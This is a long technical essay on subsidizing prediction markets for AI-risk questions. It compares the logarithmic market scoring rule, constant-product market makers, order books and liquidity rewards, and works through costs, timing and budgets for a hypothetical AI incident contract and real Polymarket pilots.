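The logarithmic market scoring rule starts from a payment to a single forecaster. If the forecaster gave probability r to the outcome that occurred, the payment is a + b ln r, where a is a constant. Someone who believes the chance of an incident is p and reports r expects, apart from the constant,

b [p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)].

The slope of this expression is b [p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r)], which is zero only when r = p, so an honest report has the highest expected payoff.

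When forecasters take turns under the scoring rule, one who moves the probability of an outcome from r to r′ earns the new payment minus the old one, or b ln(r′/r), if that outcome occurs. On the incident contract, with b at $10,000, a trader who moves the forecast from 5% to 10% gains 10,000 × ln(0.10/0.05) = $6,931 if there is an incident and loses 10,000 × ln(0.95/0.90) = $541 if there is none. Buying 7,472 Yes contracts for $541 has the same results, so the scoring rule is also a market.

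To quote prices, the program needs a formula for what any purchase costs. Let q₁ and q₂ be the numbers of Yes and No contracts sold, and let C be the total that traders have paid, both counted from a starting position that produces the opening price. If outcome i occurs, traders as a group gain qᵢ − C. The scoring rule sets this gain at b ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the current price, so pᵢ = exp((qᵢ − C)/b). The prices must add up to 1, which leaves only one possible cost function:

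C(q) = b ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b)).

The price of outcome i is then

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σ exp(qⱼ/b),

and a trader pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, show that the same recipe works with other cost functions, provided they are smooth and convex. The incident contract opens at 5% if the program starts with 29,444 more No contracts than Yes contracts on its books, because 10,000 × ln 19 = 29,444.

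If outcome i occurs, the sponsor loses what traders gain, which is b ln(final pᵢ) − b ln(opening pᵢ). A price cannot exceed 1, so the first term is at most zero and the loss is at most b ln(1/opening pᵢ). When n outcomes start with equal prices, this maximum is b ln n. For the incident contract, the sponsor can lose at most 10,000 × ln 20 = $29,957 if the incident happens and 10,000 × ln(1/0.95) = $513 if it does not.

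The opening price affects the sponsor's cost as well as the forecast. Hanson shows that the expected loss, $1,985 for the incident contract, is b times the entropy of the opening forecast, a measure of its uncertainty. This assumes that traders become certain of the answer and that the sponsor opened at its honest belief. A sponsor who believed 5% but opened at 50% would lose $6,931 whether or not the incident occurred. The first trader could expect to make $4,946 of that by moving the price to 5%, which would give the sponsor no new information.

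The number of contracts needed to move an LMSR price equals b times the change in the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Moving from 5% to 10% therefore takes 7,472 contracts, while moving from 45% to 50% takes 2,007. A scoring rule based on squared errors, like the Brier score, would require the same number for both moves. It would also let a trader push the price to exactly zero with a limited purchase of No. Under the LMSR, each further halving of a tiny probability costs another $6,931 of stake. The logarithmic rule is therefore safer for rare disasters, because no one can cheaply push the price to zero.

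### The constant-product rule

Cryptocurrency exchanges such as Uniswap use a different formula, which also works for forecasts. The market maker holds a pool of y Yes contracts and n No contracts and accepts any trade that leaves y × n unchanged. Each dollar a trader pays becomes one Yes and one No, since the pair is always worth $1. Both go into the pool, and the trader takes out Yes contracts until the product is back where it was. For a small payment of m dollars that buys x contracts,

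(y + m − x)(n + m) = yn.

Ignoring products of two small amounts, this becomes m(y + n) = xn, so the price m/x is n/(y + n).

The rule works well when a market opens at 50%, because the sponsor can put equal numbers of Yes and No contracts into the pool. A market that opens at 5% needs 19 Yes contracts in the pool for every No contract. Suppose the sponsor deposits $29,957, the most it could lose under the LMSR, and turns it into 29,957 pairs of Yes and No contracts. All the Yes contracts go into the pool, but only 1,577 of the No contracts do. The other 28,380 are worth about $26,960 at 95 cents each, or 90% of the deposit. The sponsor gets that money back if there is no incident, but it does nothing to help people trade before the market resolves.

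Manifold's version removes the idle contracts by giving the two sides different weights. It holds y^w × n^(1−w) constant, where w is fixed when the market opens. The same steps as before give a Yes price of

wn / (wn + (1 − w)y).

When y and n are equal, the price is w, so the sponsor can set w to 0.05 and open a market at 5% with its whole deposit in the pool.

The following figures show the three rules applied to the incident contract. Under each rule, the sponsor can lose at most $29,957 if the incident happens.

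| | LMSR | Plain constant product | Weighted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes contracts that move the price from 5% to 10% | 7,472 | 10,053 | 16,367 |
| What the trader pays for them | $541 | $714 | $1,140 |
| Sponsor's loss if the price ends at 1% and there is no incident | $412 | $886 | $2,373 |
| Sponsor's loss if it ends at 0.1% and there is no incident | $503 | $1,359 | $5,384 |
| Upper limit on the loss if there is no incident | $513 | $1,577 | $29,957 |

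For the same deposit, the price moves least under the weighted version. But if 2029 passes without the event, traders will buy No as the deadline approaches and push the price towards zero. The sponsor believes this outcome is 95% likely, and it could easily cost the sponsor ten times as much under the weighted version as under the LMSR. The sponsor would be paying those late buyers for information that anyone could get from the date.

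With b at about $30,000, an LMSR's price would move as much as the weighted pool's in response to small trades at the opening price. The LMSR could lose nearly $90,000 if an incident occurs but only about $1,540 if none does. A sponsor that can set aside $90,000 and trusts its own 5% estimate should prefer the LMSR. The weighted pool suits a platform like Manifold, whose users create thousands of markets and need to see their deposit and know they cannot lose more than that.

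Near 50%, the LMSR is also more liquid. If both markets open there with the same maximum loss, a small purchase moves the LMSR price about 30% less than the constant-product price. The two mechanisms belong to the same family. Wang and Yu cite a 2024 theorem that every market maker of the constant-product type offers the same trades as some market maker with a cost function, and vice versa. They also give the scoring rule behind the plain constant product, which pays −k√((1 − p)/p), where k is the square root of y × n. In choosing between the formulas, a sponsor decides how to spread its subsidy across probabilities from 0 to 1.

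### Liquidity that grows with trading

The LMSR's liquidity parameter, b, stays the same however many people trade, and Amini, Bichuch and Feinstein (2023), in *Decentralized Prediction Markets and Sports Books*, observe that LMSR prices take no account of how much cash the market maker has. A sponsor therefore has to guess the level of interest in advance. A single modest purchase will swing the price if b is too small, and ordinary traders will barely be able to move it if b is too large.

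Liquidity-sensitive designs let b rise as people trade. A well-known version sets b to a fixed fraction α of the total number of contracts outstanding. With α at 5% and 40,000 contracts at the start, b is $2,000, and the sponsor can lose at most about $5,990 on a contract that opens at 5%. When the total reaches 200,000 contracts, b has grown to $10,000 without any more money from the sponsor.

Traders pay for the growth, because the prices of Yes and No now add up to more than $1. In this example, each price exceeds the underlying probability by α times the entropy of the forecast. At 50%, both contracts cost about 53.5 cents. At 5%, Yes costs 6 cents and No costs 96, so someone who puts the risk anywhere between 4% and 6% has no reason to trade. That range is wide for an event with a forecast of only 5%. The design also helps least with questions that attract few traders, where a sponsor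 most needs help, because those markets stay close to their thin starting point.

Amini and colleagues instead let outside investors add money to the pool in return for a share of trading fees. In a constant-product pool, each trade moves the price less when the pool holds more money. But they warn that adding money after trading has begun is itself a bet. An investor who puts $1,000 into the plain constant-product pool when Yes costs 5 cents contributes 1,000 Yes contracts and 53 No contracts and keeps 947 No contracts. If an incident then drives the Yes price to nearly $1, the investor loses almost all of the $1,000. Fees from a quiet market are unlikely to cover that risk, so outside investors can't replace a sponsor on the incident contract.

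### How order books and liquidity rewards work

In an order book, a trade requires two people. If one offers to pay 6 cents for Yes and another offers 94 cents for No, the exchange turns their combined dollar into one contract of each kind. An offer to buy No at 94 cents is therefore equivalent to an offer to sell Yes at 6 cents. Traders who keep offers open on both sides are called market makers. They earn the gap between their buying and selling prices when traders accept both offers, and they lose money when a better-informed trader accepts only one.

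A sponsor can pay market makers liquidity rewards on top of what they earn from the gap between their buying and selling prices. A typical scheme checks the order book at random moments and divides a daily sum according to the size of each offer, its distance from the middle price, and whether the same trader is quoting on both sides. For example, a scheme might count only offers within 3 cents of the middle price and weight each by ((3 − d)/3)², where d is its distance from the middle in cents. An offer one cent away then has a weight of 44%, and an offer two cents away has 11%. If one trader offers 1,000 contracts on each side at one cent from the middle, another does the same at two cents, and the sponsor pays $100 a day, the first gets $80 and the second $20.

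Under the LMSR, the sponsor ultimately pays for movement of the price towards the outcome, whereas liquidity rewards pay for offers that are open when the program checks, even if nobody with any information ever trades against them. The sponsor spends the reward money however the price moves. The incident contract's maximum loss of $29,957 would fund rewards of about $27 a day until the end of 2029.

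Daily rewards may not be enough to keep market makers quoting when important news is due. Suppose a government institute will publish a report on AI incidents on Thursday. There is a 10% chance that the report will raise the probability of a serious incident from 5% to 30%, and otherwise the probability will fall to 2.2%. A market maker is offering to buy 1,000 Yes contracts at 4 cents and sell 1,000 at 6 cents. If faster traders take these offers before the market maker can cancel them, it loses $240 if the probability rises and about $18 if it falls. The expected loss is about $40, which is more than the day's reward, so the market maker would do better to cancel its offers on Wednesday night and return on Friday.

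*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews the same problem in stock markets, where public news makes every offer out of date at once and trading firms race to take the old ones. Firms must invest in speed to avoid being the slow party, and investors pay for the race through wider gaps between buying and selling prices. A sponsor can attract more people to quote prices by raising rewards before announcements, but a scheme that pays the same amount each day buys most of its liquidity on days when nothing happens.

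### Why the large platforms moved to order books

An automated market maker cannot withdraw its offers when the report comes out on Thursday. With b at $10,000, the sponsor of the incident contract would expect to lose about $415 to whoever traded first after the report, even though anyone could have read it. If the news was bad, the expected loss would be about $3,240. This is the main weakness of automated market makers in fast-moving markets. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (Feil and Nendel, 2026) explains that somebody must trade with an automated market maker to update its price, while market makers in an order book can change the price by revising their offers, without any trade.

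The cost would be high for a large exchange. If each of the nearly five thousand markets that Kalshi settles in a month opened at 50% with b at $10,000, and traders were certain of the answer by the end, Kalshi would lose almost $35 million on them. Popular markets also don't need a subsidy. Feil and Nendel report that Polymarket's market on the winner of the 2024 US presidential election attracted about $3.7 billion in trading and Kalshi's more than $500 million. Professional firms will quote prices in markets that large for their own profit. In a bachelor's thesis that reviews the literature, *Mechanisms, Efficiency and Probabilistic Accuracy of Scalable Prediction Markets*, Bergring (2025) concludes that order books beat subsidized market makers on cost and price discovery in high-volume markets, but the thesis does not test the low-volume markets that a sponsor would have to subsidize.

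Feil and Nendel model mathematically how a market maker should quote prices on a contract that pays $1 or nothing. The market maker maximizes expected wealth minus a penalty for holding a large position, both while the market is open and when it settles. A market maker who holds too many Yes contracts should therefore lower both its buying and selling prices, to sell more and buy less. In simulations, this strategy had much smaller worst losses than always quoting for the best immediate return, and only slightly lower expected profit. They also found that the size of the market maker's position matters less as the price approaches zero or one.

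That last finding is a poor guide to the incident contract. In the model, prices move continuously, and traders know no more than the market maker. Contracts on AI disasters are likely to sit at 5 cents for months and then jump, and the first buyers may have already seen the evidence. A market maker who has sold 10,000 Yes contracts at 6 cents could lose $9,400 in an afternoon.

Some exchanges avoid the race for outdated offers by holding auctions. They collect orders for a fixed period and then execute them together at a single price, so traders gain nothing by being first. But news cannot affect the price between auctions. Taiwan's stock exchange replaced frequent auctions with continuous trading in 2020, and Aldridge reports that liquidity and price efficiency improved significantly for small and medium-sized companies. Those auctions were only seconds apart, in shares with a steady flow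 of orders. Aldridge also describes theoretical work in which pooling orders keeps people trading when fear of better-informed traders would shut down a continuous market. The incident contract is closer to that case. A day's delay hardly matters over three years, and a daily auction would give scattered traders a set time to trade.

### What laboratory experiments found

The most direct comparison of these mechanisms is the laboratory test by the Policy Analysis Market's team, which found an automated market maker the most accurate. In *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets*, Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida (2009) gave each subject different clues about a set of loosely related yes-or-no variables. The smaller version had three people forecasting three variables, and the larger had six people forecasting eight, which can combine in 256 ways.

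The experimenters compared simple markets in each variable with two kinds of market in combinations of variables, a periodic auction and an automated market maker. They also had people report alone to a scoring rule, and combined those reports into a group forecast in two ways. Six people can hardly keep order books active for 255 independent probabilities, so the larger version was a fair test of the case the LMSR was built for. Still, one of the experimenters invented the LMSR, and the subjects received their clues free, so they never had to decide whether a month of research was worth the money.

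A second experiment suggests that a small group may not need a market. *Prediction Markets: Alternative Mechanisms for Complex Environments with Few Traders* (Healy et al., 2010) compared a continuous order-book market with three alternatives. When the information was complex, the market did worse than an iterated poll, in which people state forecasts, see the group's answer and revise. A poll is cheap to run and worth serious consideration for half a dozen invited specialists. But it depends on knowing whom to invite, and a market's great advantage is that strangers with good evidence can take part.

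### Markets in linked questions

The large laboratory version resembles the problem facing a sponsor with several related AI questions. Suppose the sponsor offers the incident contract and another that pays if an AI system passes a certain hacking test by the end of 2027. With separate markets, a trader who knows only that passing the test would make an incident more likely has no good way to use that knowledge. A combinatorial market uses a single market maker for every combination of answers, so people can trade on one event given another.

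Suppose the market gives a 40% chance that a system passes the test and a 5% chance of an incident, and treats the two as independent. A trader who thinks the risk of an incident would be 10% if a system passed can bet on that without betting on whether one will pass. With b at $10,000, the trader gains $6,931 if a system passes and an incident follows, loses $541 if a system passes and no incident follows, and gets the money back if no system passes. The trade raises the market's overall estimate of the chance of an incident to 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 5% = 7% and leaves the estimated chance of a system passing at 40%.

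The probability of the test stays the same only because the market uses the logarithmic rule. Hanson proves that, with three or more possible outcomes, every other market scoring rule will sometimes change that probability when someone makes this bet, even though the bettor took no risk on the test. The logarithmic rule also preserves the other links that the bet did not concern, so a computer security expert can correct one link without disturbing a policy expert's work elsewhere in the market.

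Letting traders bet on combinations of answers need not increase the subsidy. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 joint outcomes, and if these all start at the same price, the sponsor can lose at most 10,000 × ln 1,024 = $69,315, the same maximum as for ten separate markets. If the answers are related and the opening prices reflect this, the expected loss is lower, because knowing some answers leaves less to learn about the others.

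Computation is a tighter limit. In *Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, Hanson reports that such a market is easy to run when it tracks up to millions of numbers. Twenty yes-or-no questions have just over a million combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. No known method can update every such market quickly, but Wang and Yu describe faster methods for some kinds of question, including those about dates. A market on when the first serious incident will happen could let people trade on any span of time, from a year down to a day. The sponsor's maximum loss grows with the number of days covered, but using many market makers and giving less liquidity to finer divisions of time can keep the total bounded.

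Three to ten linked questions are enough for a first AI market. Traders have to understand the contracts, and each extra condition makes a contract easier to misread.

### A rule for choosing

Scoring rules suit a single forecaster, ordinary markets suit a crowd, and the LMSR is meant to work for both. Hanson sketched this comparison from theory in 2003, but no experiment has found how many traders it takes for one mechanism to become better than another, so the numbers below are rough judgments. They count people likely to trade in an ordinary week. By this measure, Polymarket's thinly traded AGI contract might have had twenty traders in June.

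| Traders in an ordinary week | News is rare | News is frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 5 | Individual scoring rule or iterated poll | The same, repeated after major news |
| About 5 to 100 | LMSR | LMSR, with orders pooled in a daily auction |
| More than about 100 | Order book with liquidity rewards, or LMSR if market makers keep withdrawing | Order book with liquidity rewards |

If it is unclear how many people will trade, the LMSR is the safer starting point because the sponsor's maximum loss is known in advance and the first trader can trade without waiting for someone to take the other side. The sponsor can switch to an order book once other people regularly post competitive offers without being paid to.

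The incident contract would probably have a few dozen regular traders and important news only a few times a year, so the LMSR suits it. On Kalshi, the sponsor could imitate an LMSR with ordinary offers, if the exchange allowed it. Starting from a price of 5 cents, it would offer to sell 1,929 Yes contracts at 6 cents, 1,648 at 7 and 1,443 at 8, and to buy 2,336 at 4, adjusting these offers after each trade. It would also have to leave them in place on the day of the institute's report, when every other market maker would have withdrawn.

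## Setting the size and timing of the subsidy

A sponsor who uses the LMSR sets the size of the subsidy by choosing b. *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (2010) calls this choice something of a "black art". It is easier if the sponsor thinks of b as the price it pays for information.

### What b pays for a better forecast

A trader who moves the price from p to r, and is right that the probability is r, expects to earn

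b × [r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))].

The part in brackets is the relative entropy of r from p, which measures how much the new forecast improves on the old one. Correcting the incident contract from 5% to 10% gives a relative entropy of 0.0207, so with b at $10,000 the researcher earns about $207 on average.

If the research takes a month and the researcher wants $2,000 for it, the sponsor would need to set b at about $97,000 and could lose about $290,000. The table gives the same calculation for other corrections.

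| Correction | Expected profit at b = $10,000 | b that would pay $2,000 | Sponsor's maximum loss at that b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 6% | $10 | $2.0 million | $6.0 million |
| 5% to 10% | $207 | $97,000 | $290,000 |
| 5% to 30% | $3,238 | $6,200 | $18,500 |
| 50% to 60% | $201 | $99,000 | $69,000 |

The payment for a small correction grows roughly with the square of the change in the forecast, so a subsidized market pays well for a discovery that overturns the forecast but almost nothing for a refinement.

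Even a b of $97,000 may be too small, because the researcher has to decide whether to start work before knowing what the research will show. Suppose a month of research has a one-in-three chance of raising the estimate to 10% and otherwise lowers it to 2.5%. With b = $10,000, the researcher's average profit is about $122. Raising that average to $2,000 would require a b of about $164,000, and the sponsor could lose about $490,000.

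The payment is also a gamble. With b at $97,000, the researcher who finds that the chance is 10% has to spend about $5,200 on Yes contracts, with a 90% chance of losing all of it and a 10% chance of gaining about $67,000. The researcher can sell early if the price rises further, but many experts would prefer an ordinary fee.

### Expected loss and worst case

The maximum loss is a poor guide to what the market will probably cost. At b = $10,000, the sponsor of the incident contract could lose up to $29,957 but should expect to lose only $1,985 if 5% is the right opening forecast. If the right forecast is 10%, the sponsor should expect to lose $3,457, because it also pays traders to correct the opening forecast.

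Raising b to $97,000 increases the expected loss to about $19,200. The sponsor still has to set aside the full $290,000, since traders won't trust a market maker that might not pay. Leaving that sum idle for three years would cost about $36,000 in lost interest at 4%, more than the expected loss. A sponsor running its own market can avoid most of this cost by keeping the reserve in Treasury bills.

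The expected loss also limits the researchers' combined earnings. *LOPMM* (Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath, 2026) uses the standard result that the operator's average loss, with the closing prices as the probabilities of the outcomes, is b times the relative entropy of the closing prices from the opening ones. So if ten people in turn improve the forecast on the incident contract, they share at most $1,985 on average, and whoever trades first after big news may take most of it.

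If the sponsor already knows who should do the research, it can simply pay that person $2,000.

### How the loss varies with the price

If new evidence raises the best estimate of the incident's probability from 5% to 6%, a trader can buy Yes from the automated market maker until the price reaches 6%, earning about $10 on average at the sponsor's expense. Loss-versus-rebalancing is the sum of the sponsor's losses from such trades, measured against a portfolio that makes the same trades at up-to-date prices. Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu (2026) point out in *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* that it is both a cost to whoever funds the market maker and the subsidy traders receive for correcting the price.

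Under the LMSR, a small price change d from price p costs the sponsor about bd²/(2p(1 − p)). A one-point move therefore costs about five times as much at 5% as at 50%. If the opening forecast was right, the sponsor loses $1,985 on average by the time the incident contract resolves, whether the evidence arrives steadily or all at once.

Moallemi and colleagues ask how to spread the sponsor's loss evenly. Their uniform-loss market maker loses the same fraction of its remaining value for each unit of information, whatever the current price. Remaining value is the further loss the sponsor should expect, which for the LMSR is b times the entropy of the current forecast. The formula for the uniform-loss market maker depends on how prices tend to move. If evidence adds up in log-odds, as it does when traders see a series of independent clues, the formula is the constant-product rule.

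The constant-product rule loses 12.5% of its remaining value per unit of information at every price. On the same assumptions, the LMSR loses 18% at a price of 50 cents, 12% at 5 cents and 9% at 1 cent. The difference at 5 cents is too small to justify using the constant-product rule for the incident contract, where it would leave 90% of the deposit idle.

Other kinds of news lead to different formulas. In a sports match or an election count, for example, the outcome depends on whether a running score ends above zero. Moallemi and colleagues show that in such cases the constant-product rule loses value at a rate that grows without limit as the price approaches zero or one.

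A uniform loss gives outside investors no reason to withdraw their money at particular prices, and any other formula would lose value faster at some price. But the sponsor may care more about some prices than others. If a regulator would act once the risk passed 10%, information near 10% is worth more than information near 60%. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) proves that, for a given maximum loss, no market maker can offer more liquidity than another at every price.

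### Spending early or late

If b stays constant, much of the subsidy may go to people who trade near the end. In the running-score model of Moallemi and colleagues, information arrives faster as the deadline approaches. Their formulas imply that a uniform-loss market maker with constant liquidity incurs half its expected loss in the last quarter of the contract's term. For a three-year contract, that is the last nine months, when a government has little time left to use the forecast.

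To lose money at a constant rate instead, the market maker has to withdraw liquidity as the deadline approaches. In their example, it has half its original liquidity when a quarter of the time remains. They also give a schedule that has the same total expected loss but spends more at the beginning. It starts with twice as much liquidity as the constant-loss schedule and falls below it after about 41% of the contract's life. Spending more early makes sense for AI risk because preparing a new safety rule or testing program can take years.

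When the sponsor lowers b during trading, the program can adjust its books to keep the price the same, and the maximum loss never rises. When the sponsor raises b at price p, the maximum loss if the incident happens rises by the increase in b times ln(1/p). Adding $10,000 to b therefore requires another $29,957 of reserve when Yes is at 5 cents, but only $12,040 at 30 cents. The sponsor should announce its rules for changing b in advance, so that traders don't suspect it of reacting to their positions.

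### News that arrives in bursts

These schedules assume that prices move continuously. The price of the incident contract is more likely to jump, and the largest jump would follow the incident itself. If an AI system caused a disaster without warning while Yes was at 5 cents, the sponsor would lose the whole $29,957 to the first traders to act on the news. This possibility accounts for about $1,500 of the expected loss of $1,985, so about three quarters of the subsidy could pay for information that would soon be public anyway.

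The sponsor can avoid most of this by having the market pause as soon as there is a credible report of a serious incident. Anyone who bought Yes beforehand still gets paid, but latecomers can't take the rest of the subsidy. Someone other than the sponsor should decide when to pause, since a sponsor that paused too readily could deprive traders of legitimate profits. A daily auction also helps, because it leaves several hours to act.

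The sponsor can lower b before scheduled news. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (Dudík, Frongillo and Wortman Vaughan, 2014) describes market makers that stop paying for a fact just before it becomes public but continue to pay for other information. Suppose traders are betting on which quarter the first serious incident will happen in. When a quarter ends without one, everyone can see that the quarter is ruled out, so nobody deserves a reward for betting against it. The method removes or reduces that reward, preserves the information in the market's prices about later quarters and leaves the maximum loss unchanged. The sponsor needs to know which announcements are scheduled, but not what they will reveal.

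A cruder version would be enough for the incident contract. The sponsor could lower b from $10,000 to $1,000 before the government institute's report on Thursday, then restore it that afternoon. Fast traders would still correct the price after the report, but they would take about $42 on average instead of $415. If the report was reassuring and the price had fallen to 2.2 cents, returning b to $10,000 would raise the maximum loss to about $37,300. A sponsor with only $29,957 in reserve should therefore raise b no higher than about $8,080.

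The reduction in b should last hours rather than weeks. With b at $1,000, anyone can push the price from 5 to 10 cents for $54. In the weeks before the report, the sponsor also wants people to investigate what it might contain, so that is a good time for b to be high.

*The Market Is the Reward* (2026) suggests spreading a fixed budget over a contract's life according to when evidence arrives. The sponsor should spend more when individuals are likely to have discovered something and less when everybody is about to learn it, which is consistent with lowering b before news. The paper's simulations also suggest improving liquidity before information. Perfecting liquidity raised a score of market quality by 0.37 when it was the first improvement and by nothing when it was the last, while better information added 0.09 when it came first and 0.33 when it came last. Simulated traders may not behave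 like real ones, but this order makes sense because evidence does little to improve a market's forecasts if nobody can trade on it.

### A $6,040 pilot on Polymarket

Ezra Brodey, a former head of markets at a small exchange, tested a subsidy on Polymarket in 2023. *Subsidize Real Money Prediction Markets on High Impact Topics* describes his plan to use an automated market maker as "dumb money" that would attract better-informed traders. Investors put in $8,000, and a collaborator abroad ran the program because Americans could not legally trade on Polymarket.

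The pilot committed $6,040 to six markets. Brodey recorded these results while some of the contracts were still open.

| Question | Committed | Reported gain or loss | Problem with the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Ukraine cut Russia's land bridge to Crimea? | $2,960 | −$2,942 | Average price far above the $1 a contract can pay |
| Is the room-temperature superconductor real? | $1,210 | −$938 | None of any size |
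| Will North Korea test a nuclear weapon? | $805 | −$454 | Omits $249 of contracts still held |
| Will there be a military intervention in Niger? | $455 | −$28 | Omits $48 of contracts still held |
| Will Russia and Ukraine declare a ceasefire? | $305 | −$41 | $264 unaccounted for |
| Does GPT-4 have at least 500 billion parameters? | $305 | +$11 | $109 unaccounted for |

The total reported loss was $4,391, and two thirds of it came from the land-bridge market, so a funder would learn little from the average loss alone about what the next market might cost. The errors in the individual rows partly cancel out. If the sponsor's loss is the $6,040 minus the cash and contracts left over, the total is $4,447.

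Brodey credited the subsidy with $76,292 of trading and reported that each dollar of liquidity had produced $17.37 of volume. That figure is the volume divided by the $4,391 lost; dividing the volume by the $6,040 committed gives $12.63. The $17.37 figure reasonably measures what the trading cost, but a funder deciding how much money to raise needs the $12.63 figure. The pilot had no comparison group, so neither figure shows how much of the trading would have happened without the subsidy.

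Getting questions listed was also difficult. Polymarket wanted markets that would resolve soon and might go viral, and it turned down some that it had earlier accepted. It never published planned markets on Libyan elections and an Iranian nuclear deal, and the AI regulation market that Brodey particularly wanted didn't happen. The only AI question in the pilot received $305.

Brodey rated the project eight out of ten. According to Astral Codex Ten's *impact market mini grants results*, the judges who decided how much to repay its investors agreed that it had worked, but couldn't see what it added to the many real-money markets already on Polymarket. They valued it at $600. Brodey concluded that automated market makers suit fast-moving news but lose heavily when prices shift. He proposed that a larger project employ a trader to offer a lot of liquidity at regular intervals.

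### Volume and accuracy

*Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026) compared popularity with forecast quality in 679 of Polymarket's 1,000 largest markets. It counted a market as well forecast if its price a week before resolution was within 25 cents of the final payout. Nineteen of the most popular markets failed this test, and they accounted for 22.1% of the money traded in the sample.

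Most of that money was bet on the 2024 US presidential election. A week before Donald Trump won, the Yes contract on him was priced at 66.7 cents. That price fails the test, although it may have been an excellent forecast of a close race. The incident contract would pass at 5 cents if no incident occurred, even if nobody had ever traded it.

Overall, about 89% of the popular markets passed, compared with 71% of the less popular ones. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of questions that attract crowds, and every market in the sample was large compared with typical markets on AI risk. The study therefore can't show whether a sponsor would make the price more accurate by paying for an extra $76,000 of trading.

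### Thirty dollars a day for AI markets

An active Polymarket trader proposed in 2025 that donors pay for liquidity rewards on AI questions. Donors would spend $30 a day on each of ten markets for six months, or about $55,000 in total. At the time, Polymarket was spending an average of $17,000 a day on rewards, but its market on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad received only $5 a day.

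The trader expected $30 a day to attract much more liquidity, with diminishing returns beyond that. The trader also argued that the most profitable traders ignore markets where they can't bet much. Rewards should also work better on slow-moving questions, where market makers are less likely to lose money to faster traders. The trader acknowledged a conflict of interest, since they stood to gain from any money that flowed into Polymarket.

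The ten-market trial does not seem to have taken place. Polymarket had no formal way for outsiders to fund rewards in 2025, but van Haaster's *Polymarket Opens the Pipes* reports that anyone can now sponsor liquidity on any market. TradeInformer's *What are Sponsor Rewards on Polymarket and how do they work?* explains that a sponsor deposits a sum and sets a daily limit, so $1,000 at $100 a day lasts ten days.

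The best evidence of what these rewards buy comes from a Polymarket market on whether Jesus Christ would return before 2027. On 17 February 2026, somebody added about $70,000 in rewards to it, more than the 2025 plan would have spent on all ten AI markets. *How Sponsored Liquidity Rewards Rewired Polymarket's Jesus Market*, a case study by the data company Telonex, compared the week before with the three days after.

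| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active market makers | 302 | 639 |
| Share of volume handled by the five largest | 56.5% | 36.9% |
| How often someone could buy $100,000 of Yes | 4.3% of the time | 100% of the time |
| Large trades after which the best offers refilled within 30 seconds | 27.3% | 49.9% |

The amount on offer at the best price rose more than twentyfold, and pushing the price up by one cent became nearly eight times as expensive. Yes cost only 3 or 4 cents, so the market resembled the incident contract in price. But market makers had little reason to fear that someone knew more than they did about the Second Coming. On the incident contract, they would have to worry about better-informed employees of AI companies, and would probably offer less for the same reward. The test also lasted only three days, and Telonex did not measure accuracy.

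The incident contract's low price also limits who can earn rewards. Under the formula in Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards*, a market maker who offers only to buy or only to sell can earn a reduced reward if the middle price is between 10 and 90 cents. Outside that range, rewards go only to people who offer both, so someone willing only to sell Yes would earn nothing. To quote 1,000 contracts on each side of the incident contract, at 4 and 6 cents, a market maker has to put up $40 to buy Yes and $940 to buy No.

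AI markets also compete with sports for market makers. Polymarket offered more than $5 million in rewards on sports and esports in April 2026, or over $165,000 a day. Offering $30 a day on each of ten AI markets would have added less than 0.2% to that amount.

### A $10 million plan

The economists Andrey Fradkin and Ezra Karger propose a much larger program in Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*. They ask AI companies, other large technology firms and philanthropists to pay for markets on official employment figures and AI capabilities, because forecasters disagree widely about AI's effect on jobs and wages and few have a financial reason to work out detailed predictions. The funders could bet on both sides themselves, which exposes them to losses, or sponsor rewards for other people who do so. Fradkin and Karger prefer sponsorship and hope that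 active markets will eventually sustain themselves.

Fradkin and Karger admit that nobody has a good sense of how large the subsidy should be, so they want to begin with a four-month design phase costing $250,000. They would interview exchanges and market makers, draft contracts, study the legal position and estimate the subsidy required. None of the $250,000 would go to traders. If the results were promising, they would seek about $10 million for the full project. The design phase's page on the funding site Manifund is still taking pledges and shows nothing raised so far.

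A rough calculation suggests that $10 million is a sensible order of magnitude. If the sponsor used all of it to cover maximum losses on 100 contracts that opened at 50%, it could set b at about $144,000 on each. Someone who correctly moved a price from 50% to 60% would then expect to earn about $2,900, enough to pay for some serious work. The same money would cover only about 34 contracts like the incident contract, with b at $97,000 on each.

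Fradkin and Karger list several ways the project could fail, including a lack of money, hostile regulation and too few traders. They also consider that traders might not be able to build models that improve on other forecasts. A larger subsidy would help attract more traders, but it can't help them forecast an outcome that is unpredictable.

### A budget for a small portfolio

A sponsor with less than $150,000 can still run a useful trial if it doesn't pay for the same information twice. Suppose it wants to extend the incident contract to cover smaller incidents, with at least 10 deaths or $100 million in losses. If it ran separate markets for the lower threshold and the serious one, opening at 20% and 5% with b at $10,000 on each, it could lose $46,051, because a serious incident would make both contracts pay. A single market with three outcomes (no incident, a smaller one only, or a serious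 one) would cut the maximum loss to $29,957 and the expected loss from $6,989 to $6,129.

The savings can be larger when more questions are related. Moshrefi and colleagues designed a market maker for parlays, which are bets that several events will all turn out a certain way. Their design shares information between related combinations of outcomes. When they replayed the trading on 83 basketball games, it made $31, while separate markets for each combination lost $174,050.

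In the budget below, b is $10,000 throughout. The opening prices and running costs are invented but meant to be realistic, and the expected losses assume that the opening prices are right.

| Item | Money needed | Expected spending |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident (5%), smaller incident only (15%) or neither (80%), by the end of 2029 | $29,957 | $6,129 |
| AI passes a certain hacking test by the end of 2027 (40%) | $9,163 | $6,730 |
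| Five AI developers disclose break-ins by their models during 2027 (30%) | $12,040 | $6,109 |
| Judging panel | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Drafting and legal advice | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Software and monitoring | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Five payments for research | $10,000 | $10,000 |
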